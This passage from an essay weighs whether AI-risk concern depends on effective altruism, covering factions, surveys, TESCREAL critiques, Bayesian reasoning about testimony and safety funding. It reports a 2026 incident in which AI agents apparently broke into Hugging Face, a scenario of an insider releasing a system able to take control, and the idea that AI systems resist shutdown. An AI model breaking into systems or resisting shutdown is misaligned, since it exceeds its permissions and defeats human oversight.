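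Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, lists Hinton as a "safetyist" and treats effective altruists as a separate group who mostly provide the money. The boundary is less clear than that, since the guide counts Yudkowsky as an effective altruist although he belongs to the rationalists and does research and advocacy himself.

The examples of Hinton, Bengio and Russell show that someone can reach this worry from computer science and ordinary concern for family and strangers. They don't show that the worry is correct, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, dismisses the fear of extinction.

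### Hendrycks's case against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He argues in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay AI Frontiers published in September 2026, that the moral outlook of many effective altruists makes extinction more likely. The essay came out just as the political row over EA was starting.

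Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, which counts the wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AIs became sentient and could feel far more pleasure than people while using less energy, the theory would favour giving them the resources, even if people went without. He cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss such "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that would give them 99.99 per cent of resources and leave humans the rest.

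Hendrycks also argues that people with utilitarian leanings hold influential jobs at AI companies, above all at Anthropic. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction, but he thinks they could face a choice that risks it. In his example, the public votes to limit AI's power and keep people in charge. A utilitarian who thinks AIs would govern better, and who counts the AIs' future happiness, might regard the vote as a disastrous mistake and release a system able to take control. Hendrycks wants the government to treat this as an insider threat. He also recommends "Eigenism", the theory that you should care about others in proportion to how closely you are connected to them.

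The first part of the argument is philosophically sound. If only total wellbeing matters, the best possible world might not include humans. The argument is much weaker when it moves from the theory to the staff of AI companies. Hendrycks quotes an estimate by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because AI would be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's impressions, not survey results. EA is also broader than utilitarianism, and MacAskill complained to Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that people confuse the two. But so many EA members lean towards utilitarianism that Hendrycks's worry isn't absurd.

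Effective altruists had their own objections. In the replies to *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum post that recommended the essay to members, one commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes where it leads, and added that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Another thought Eigenism might excuse sexism or racism, because people often feel closer to people who resemble them. Whoever is right about ethics, Hendrycks accepts that AI could wipe out humanity but rejects the moral theory that critics often blame for that idea.

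### Priests, populists and socialists

The Catholic Church starts from the dignity of each person, which it says no one may sacrifice to increase total happiness. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of January 2025, two Vatican offices cited some researchers' warning that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of humanity, and called for it to be taken seriously.

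Texas Public Radio describes two figures on the American right, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, as worried about jobs, child safety, the political power of technology companies, and threats to traditional and religious values. In September 2026 Bannon appeared at a conference in Washington with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. They agreed on little except that the companies need restraining. Sanders wanted an immediate pause in AI development, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than people in every domain) and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and a complete technological break with China.

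Some critics of effective altruism also favour restraint in AI. A Defense Department post presented "Americanism" as opposed to effective altruism and promised American dominance in AI. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who had declared Americanism incompatible with transhumanism, the hope of remaking humans through technology, proposed a law in 2025 that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal tests, including for loss of control. On the left, *Current Affairs* mocked the movement as "Defective Altruism" in 2022. The magazine's more recent article "If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist" argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is among them.

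People from several of these camps had already signed the same statement, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. So did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

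The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, threats to dignity and national security, and extinction, so a signature is weak evidence of which of these a signatory fears most. Belonging to the AI safety community doesn't imply support for a ban either. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a split between people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and people who oppose the race altogether. Many people with roots in EA work at the companies that are racing.

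### Catastrophe without superintelligence

Although the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call forecasts of human extinction from AI too unreliable to guide policy, they think the world neglects catastrophic risks. They explained why in October 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They proposed that the people giving AI companies' warnings are sincere but wrong, whereas public debate had treated the warnings as either true or a ploy.

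Narayanan and Kapoor begin by crediting effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness, and they don't object to the movement's expected-value calculations about pandemics. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At least eleven high-level panels have recommended better preparations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

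Narayanan and Kapoor consider cybersecurity even worse prepared. Insurers at Lloyd's of London won't cover the most severe attacks by states, because the losses could exceed what the market can bear. A chain of failures could take down most of the internet for a long time. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet, the two thought the wording was somewhat exaggerated but the possibility was worth studying. They also worry about slow damage, such as chatbots drawing readers away from the news sites that pay for journalism.

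Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with EA about longtermism and existential risk from AI. In their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them, but that many bottlenecks stand between a capable system and such effects. Because he and Kapoor think AI amplifies existing dangers, they would spend money mostly on resilience. For instance, they would rather guard against an AI-assisted plague by improving pandemic defences than by trying to make chatbots share human values.

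People can reject the extinction story and still accept most of the practical conclusion that AI deserves serious precautions. But their position depends on separating well-grounded dangers from speculative ones, which is hard to do. Nobody has seen AI cause human extinction, but nobody has seen a swarm of agents take over the internet either. The July attack on Hugging Face also made some kinds of loss of control less speculative.

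The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects superintelligence more bluntly. Yet in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he calls the testing behind such incidents negligent and compares it to releasing experimental self-driving cars on a motorway, hoping one will finish the course. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, he says the danger comes from persistent agents that companies equip with dangerous tools and leave to run for days without supervision.

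### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, which gives some idea of how common the worry is among them. Its main question on catastrophe is how likely progress in AI is to wipe out humanity or bring about its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version in the 2023 round, which Jones cites, gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on that round, report that, depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

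AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question had risen to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

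Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that most of these respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. He cites the survey as evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. It is also evidence against the idea that only effective altruists worry about AI, since any given respondent is very unlikely to belong to the movement.

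There are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience was asked much the same question and gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent. Researchers also answer inconsistently. In the 2024 round they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098.

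Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the 2023 survey framed the question and links that framing to EA's preoccupation with speculative futures. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead let people answer in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse and 9 per cent misinformation. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks.

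The two results are compatible because the surveys measure different things. Someone can put a 10 per cent chance on disaster when a questionnaire asks for a number and still worry most about the fake videos she sees every day. Together the surveys suggest that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but very few make it their chief concern. Effective altruists who work on AI risk are unusual mainly in how high they rank it.

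Broader definitions of catastrophe produce higher estimates of risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports an MIT study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that over half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

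### What the public thinks

The public is worried too. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an appeal to readers of 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast. He wants voters to press for caution, so he has an interest in presenting them as allies, but he also admits the issue is not yet very important to them.

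Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a gap between concern and salience. People express concern when pollsters ask about AI, but few name it when asked what matters most. In Gallup's polls, about 0.5 per cent of Americans call AI or advancing technology the country's most important problem, and many of those are probably thinking of a data centre near their home. The agents' attacks in summer 2026 got few headlines. Public attention rose only in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

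Polls therefore partly support both sides. Concern about AI is far too common to be confined to a movement with a few thousand active members, but the belief that AI matters more than anything else is still rare outside the groups that build it or study its dangers.

### Effective altruists with other priorities

People in the movement don't have to hold that belief either. About two-thirds of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey did not call AI risk a top priority, and global health and poverty ranked close behind AI risk. By the official definition, someone who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and never thinks about AI is as much an effective altruist as a researcher at Anthropic.

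Some effective altruists doubt the risk itself, and Bates's low estimate came from an EA funder's contest. Others object to the priority it receives. Peter Singer, an effective altruist whose drowning child thought experiment inspired the movement, warned in a 2021 article that viewing today's problems through the lens of existential risk can shrink them to almost nothing and justify almost anything.

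### Whether they reached their views independently

A critic may reply, with some justice, that many of these outsiders learned to worry from insiders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the fear of extinction from rationalist blogs to the bestseller lists and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Hendrycks has credited a programme run by 80,000 Hours with steering him towards AI safety, though he denies being an advocate of EA. His centre and Russell's have both taken grants from Open Philanthropy.

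If ten professors worry because they all read the same book, their agreement is not ten separate pieces of evidence. The surveys have the same problem. Researchers in 2024 had been hearing about extinction for years, and part of the rise in their estimates may come from the publicity. But influence has run in both directions. Good wrote about the intelligence explosion long before Bostrom and Yudkowsky took it up, and Russell's textbook raised the prospect of AI research succeeding in 1995. Hinton's point about copies that share what they learn comes from his own field.

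People can also learn an argument from effective altruists without accepting their ethics. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark describes taking an online course on AI alignment in 2026 from a group with deep ties to EA. He was especially unsettled by the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. But when other students argued that one must always reason from consequences, he sided with Kant, who held that people must never be treated merely as a means.

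## Whether a concern is discredited by where it came from

Critics of AI safety often attack the history of the worry as well as the reasons for it. Some say that the fear of losing control of AI belongs to a set of futurist ideas with an ugly past. Others point out that the people giving warnings went to the same conferences, worked for the same organisations and took money from the same donors. If either charge is right, the number of people giving warnings is a poor guide to how seriously to take the warnings.

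### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the fullest case that the ideas form a package in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in 2024. Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They blame seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

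- Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death.
- Extropians, an organised transhumanist group of the 1990s, discussed uploading minds and settling other planets.
- Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people, and want to help bring that about.
- Cosmists, in the modern sense, hope that people will merge with technology, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
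- Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists make up the rest.

Gebru and Torres begin by tracing transhumanism back to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that some eugenicists thought if breeding could perfect humanity, they should go further and create a superior species. Genetic engineering later made it seem possible to alter people within one generation, and Gebru and Torres call the movements that took up this hope a second wave of eugenics.

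They then show that the movements share members. Torres's example is Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects the singularity and helped found longtermism. He has close ties to the rationalists, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

The movements also share goals and attitudes. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes how Gebru and Torres treat utopia and apocalypse as closely linked. An AGI would solve all our problems if it had the right values and destroy us if it had the wrong ones. Prominent people who warn of destruction still think utopia is worth the risk. Gebru and Torres also find the prejudices of the old eugenicists throughout the movements, such as a fixation on IQ and support for Charles Murray, whose work on intelligence they consider racist.

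Billionaires sympathetic to the movements have given them tens of billions of dollars, and Gebru and Torres argue that this money and these ideas drive the race to AGI, even though many people working on it do not share the beliefs. They consider the race unsafe because nobody can write adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas the makers of a system with a definite task can work out what it should and should not do and test it accordingly. They also argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do. They conclude that developers should build systems for well-defined tasks.

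The engineering argument does not depend on the rest, since someone who has never heard of Julian Huxley could accept that a system without a defined purpose is hard to test. Many AI safety researchers would agree. Torres goes further in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), saying that even the best outcome of the AI race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". So one of the movement's harshest critics also thinks that AGI could end humanity. Torres objects to the future that effective altruists want and to their part in starting the race.

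### How tightly the package holds together

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of this account. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will kill people whom AI could have saved. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as agreeing on a great deal, such as choosing leaders by vote. Truthdig reported that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a time, though he may have been joking.

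Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to colonise space. The ancestry also fits some of the seven movements much better than others. Effective altruism descends mainly from Peter Singer's argument about poverty and from charity evaluation. Torres replies that Singer himself endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book. That is a serious objection to Singer's ethics, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system will resist being switched off.

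Torres describes the dispute between people like Yudkowsky and people like Andreessen as a family quarrel, and says the two sides imagine the same future and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. This disagreement may be a detail to a historian of ideas, but it is close to the whole question for a government deciding whether to restrict AI.

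Torres also fears that people who count trillions of future lives could justify almost any cruelty to those alive now. Torres cites Yudkowsky's claim that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than giving an unimaginably large number of people a barely noticeable irritation in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of all kinds use repugnant examples to test their principles and rarely act on them. Brennan admits that the danger lies in effective altruists acting on some of their philosophy, but says most of them stop well before the wildest conclusions. They call this "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan concedes that few can explain why they stopped where they did.

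Brennan then challenges Torres, who has called for an end to technological innovation, by asking what would happen to premature babies in intensive care. This is a fair objection to Torres's alternative, but it is irrelevant as a defence of the seven movements.

Two other critics think the paper is selective or unfair. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that what counts as polemical depends on the reader, and that such dangerous ideas are worth being upset about. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who works on AI safety, is harsher and calls the method "grievance archaeology" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Yet he grants that Torres has a point about the sociology, since the heads of the three leading AI companies signed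 a public warning about extinction and kept racing.

The acronym usefully describes a social world in which people with very different plans for AI know each other and read the same books, but it is much less helpful for working out what any one of them believes.

### Friends, employers and donors

In autumn 2026, critics on the American right made a more personal argument. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, investigated the calls for slower AI development that followed the July attack on Hugging Face and claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists.

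The Review documents many links. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow automated AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it. One of Guidelight's leaders has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for an EA grantmaker. Encode has received money from two funders prominent in the movement. People with long-standing ties to EA founded METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, and the three experts who wrote their 91-page report had all worked for EA organisations or groups close to the movement. The Review also lists marriages, shared flats and former relationships. Two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after the attack became public had both taken donations from Anthropic.

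Its most striking evidence concerns Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted the announcement within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his scenarios of AI catastrophe.

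From this the Review infers that effective altruists "manipulated" the attack to rally researchers, politicians and the public. The 18 minutes show that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, and the quick reposts suggest that some allies knew what was coming. The evidence for a plan that covered the whole summer is much weaker. One would expect the letter, the report and the resignation to involve people who knew each other if a network had coordinated everything, but also if a small field of specialists had worried about rogue AI for years and then saw OpenAI's agents break into another company. Telling these explanations apart would take something like messages or instructions that connect the separate steps, and the Review presents none. Some of its links are also weak, since an account on the EA Forum may belong to a critic.

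Even a coordinated campaign could be right. The Review does not dispute that the attack happened, and it admits that the campaigners' recommendations "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk". It then asks whether safety is a cover for other motives, without naming any.

The blogger who writes as DataRepublican announced a map of the EA network in the same weeks. The post introducing it recounts how right-wing commentators on X traced the funding behind the calls for a slowdown, came across non-profits such as METR, and kept finding the label "effective altruism". The post itself documents few links and argues mostly from philosophy. It says that effective altruists value a future life as much as a present one and do not put humans above animals as a matter of principle. As an example, DataRepublican cites research by Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement, and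 reads it as treating 32 shrimps as equal to one human, but concedes that the researchers disclaim any absolute exchange rate.

DataRepublican concludes from this that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction is above zero, and that they may consider it essential to stop AI by any means necessary. Some longtermist arguments do have this form. But members surveyed in 2024 were on average undecided about being risk-neutral, and as Brennan notes, hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of AI catastrophe. The most worried people think the chance is large and the catastrophe would come soon.

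The post also contains an example that is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. Suppose that research on dangerous viruses has a 70 per cent chance of preventing the next swine flu and a 1 per cent chance of releasing a virus that kills 10 million people. DataRepublican expects many conservatives to forbid the research. They would be refusing a likely benefit because of an unlikely disaster, one that amounts to an expected 100,000 deaths. DataRepublican acknowledges that they can reason their way to the same answer as effective altruists.

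Gebru and Torres blame this set of ideas for driving the race to AGI, while DataRepublican accuses the people who hold them of trying to stop AI. Both have evidence, because people from the same circles founded Anthropic and signed letters calling for a slowdown. Knowing that someone came from those circles therefore tells you little about which policy they support.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he saw a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the structure because experiments on benzene support it, not because of his vision. Likewise, whether Russell or a eugenicist thought of the coffee-fetching robot argument, it depends on whether a machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

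Josh Marshall, founder of the American political site Talking Points Memo, applied the point to the dispute of September 2026. He considers the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (ERL, as he abbreviates them) a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and it gives him pause that so many people who fear AI belong to that world. But he writes that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

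The same goes for the critics. Torres was a longtermist for years and now calls themself an "ardent apostate". A former believer may hold a grudge or may know damaging facts that outsiders don't, and in either case readers have to check what Torres says about the movement. Likewise, Brennan's membership of the rationalist community doesn't show that Brennan is wrong.

### When origin is evidence

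Marshall is still right to pause. Few people can check an argument about neural networks, so most rely on testimony, and the value of testimony depends on how the witness came to believe it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this can matter. The figures below are illustrative and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

Suppose you start with a 5 per cent probability that some danger is real. The odds are then 1 to 19. An expert now warns you about it, and you think she is twice as likely to give this warning if the danger is real as she would be if it were not. Her warning doubles the odds. If four more experts give the same warning, and each has looked into the matter separately, the odds double five times:

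1:19 → 2:19 → 4:19 → 8:19 → 16:19 → 32:19

The probability is now 32 ÷ (32 + 19), or about 63 per cent. If you later learn that all five read the same report and repeated it, you have only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 2 to 19 and the probability is 2 ÷ 21, or about 9.5 per cent.

Most real cases lie in between. If the other four experts read the report but also did a little checking of their own, each might multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of 2. The odds would then be about 4.1 to 19, a probability of about 18 per cent.

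Discrediting the witnesses can at most remove what their testimony added. If it turns out that all five would have given the warning whatever the facts were, the probability returns to 5 per cent, not to zero. To lower it further, you would need evidence that the danger is unreal, or witnesses who are more likely to give a warning when there is no danger.

DataRepublican makes an argument of this legitimate kind in claiming that effective altruists would be just as scared if nobody had invented AI. If that were true, their fear would not be evidence about AI. The claim is hard to test, but the movement's record counts somewhat against it. Members came to rank AI as high a priority as global poverty only after the technology had advanced enormously. Fashion and social pressure may explain part of that change, but a constant tendency to fear catastrophe does not explain it well.

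### Which warnings are independent

People who don't share effective altruism's moral outlook can warn about AI without adding new evidence of the danger. The Vatican's note on AI starts from Catholic moral teaching, but its warning about human survival comes from researchers. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry broaden the political support for the call to ban superintelligence, but they add almost nothing to the technical case for a ban.

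The endorsements of September 2026 are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* within hours, according to The Stanford Review. They can hardly have investigated separately in that time, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and others interested in AGI. Their support would still mean something if slowing down cost their companies money, but it would mean less if, as some critics suspect, regulation protected the leading companies from new competitors.

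The Wall Street Journal, which Marshall cites, found that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist subculture, so his belief that AI may kill everyone is probably not independent of Yudkowsky's. Anything he saw for himself at Anthropic would be independent, and so would a document or test result that outsiders could examine. The claim that drew the most attention, that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, is only partly independent. Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues thought, but many of them had learned to think about AI in the same circles.

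Turing and Wiener are more likely to have reached the concern independently. Good probably did too, though his case is a little less clear because he was Turing's wartime colleague. Hinton drew on his own field, but by 2023 he had also had plenty of chances to hear other people's fears.

The attack on Hugging Face is the example that depends least on anyone's philosophy. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it themselves, though OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stay silent. METR's and Redwood's investigators have ties to EA, which is a reason to check how they interpreted the agents' behaviour, but those ties cannot explain the break-in.

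All this suggests that there are a handful of separate lines of evidence, most of them about premises 2 and 3, though it doesn't tell us how many independent witnesses there are. It also suggests that the long lists of signatories add less evidence than their length implies. Reassurance should be discounted too, because investors who call the fear of AI a cult also read each other, and many of them stand to profit if governments leave AI alone.

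### How values shape which risks get studied

A field's origins can also influence which questions people ask, without making any of its claims false. This is the most persuasive point in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems and their effects on people's rights. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to how longtermists and effective altruists choose among risks.

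They make three criticisms. The first is that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as inevitable, so the debate becomes about how to align it and ignores the option of not building it. The second is that estimates of AI risk look like measurements but are personal judgements collected from experts. The third is that the mathematics seems neutral but is not. It is easy to multiply a small probability by trillions of lives, but dignity and justice have no obvious number, so they tend to be left out.

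Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of events. Human rights violations could erode democracy, weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate could fail to deal with threats to their existence. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention, perhaps because it is harder to model. They admit that showing how common such a bias is would take empirical research.

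Some of Loi and colleagues' criticism applies only to an extreme version of longtermism. They define it as the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, whereas MacAskill calls the long-term future *a* key moral priority. The case for AI precautions based on the lives of people now alive doesn't depend on counting trillions of future lives. And people who call for a ban on superintelligence evidently don't think it is inevitable. Loi and colleagues also argue that companies like to talk about extinction because doing so doesn't threaten their business. That argument was more convincing in 2025 than it was the following September, when the head of Anthropic asked the government to help limit the pace of AI development.

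Brennan claims that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts rather than values. On this account, people will worry more about climate change than AI unless they expect AI to drive us extinct within 30 years. Brennan also argues that longtermism could make climate change a higher priority. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and if that were the largest such risk, longtermists ought to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. They don't campaign for a ban, because they believe other risks are greater.

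But someone first has to decide which probabilities to estimate. If a funder pays a hundred researchers to look for ways in which AI could escape control, and one to look for ways in which it could weaken the courts, then after ten years the literature will contain far more about escape, whichever danger is greater. Even if every paper is correct, a reader who judged the two risks by the number of papers would be misled. A single alarming experiment can mislead in a similar way. If the researchers tried a thousand set-ups and reported the worst, the result shows what a system can do but gives very little evidence of how often it will do it.

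Whether attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms is a separate question, and the limited evidence suggests that it doesn't. Häggström points out that a new worry could draw more people to the whole subject of AI's effects on society, which would help AI ethics too. He reports two preliminary studies. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources after extinction risk filled the news in spring 2023, and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people were more willing to support action on problems such as bias after reading about AI safety concerns. As Häggström acknowledges, much else happened in AI in 2023. People in an experiment can also express support without giving anything up. Grant money given to one project can't go to another, so the effect on research budgets could be quite different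 from the effect on public opinion.

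## How far AI safety depends on effective altruist money and people

AI safety can rest on arguments that anyone could accept and still depend on effective altruism for salaries and recruits. If every donor with ties to the movement stopped giving tomorrow, the reasons for worrying about AI would be as good as before, but many of the people who study the risks would be looking for other work.

### Who pays

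Critics name Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, more often than any other donor. Much of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

A few such donors appear repeatedly. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* reports that Coefficient Giving provides most of the money for the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts when powerful AI will arrive. It also links two of Encode AI's funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, to Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

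The share of AI safety spending that comes from EA-linked donors depends on what one counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that charities spend $100 million a year on AI safety, $60 million of it from EA-linked donors, and that AI companies spend $400 million on their own safety teams. EA-linked donors then provide 60 per cent of the charitable money but only 12 per cent of the total. The second percentage is far harder to estimate than the first, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety and much of that work also improves the product.

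Figures are available for one part of the field, outside testing of advanced models. The American government's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, announced $71 million in new commitments in six months, about seven times the American centre's annual budget. Donors may spread such commitments over several years, so METR's yearly income is probably lower than that pace suggests.

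Companies have since announced much larger sums. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating Anthropic's models, according to the AFP report *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* in The Straits Times. Together that is about $400 million a year, forty times the American centre's budget. Private donors became so important to outside testing partly because the American government spent so little on it. The government's centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

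METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though companies give it free access to their models for testing. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed in September 2026 that METR ultimately relies on Moskovitz, who owned a stake in Anthropic, and that media stories of "AI doom" push up the value of that stake. Protos reported his claim without checking it. Forbes had previously reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion.

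Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Moskovitz's reply answers the suspicion of private profit, but a foundation with billions in Anthropic shares still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Groups it funds might therefore go easy on Anthropic. They have a less obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, unless frightening stories attract investors.

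AI safety has already lost one very large donor, the Future Fund, which closed when FTX went bankrupt in 2022. The fund had given $17.9 million to a single grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy. The field kept growing, but Moskovitz was still funding it, so nobody knows how it would manage without either donor.

### Where the researchers come from

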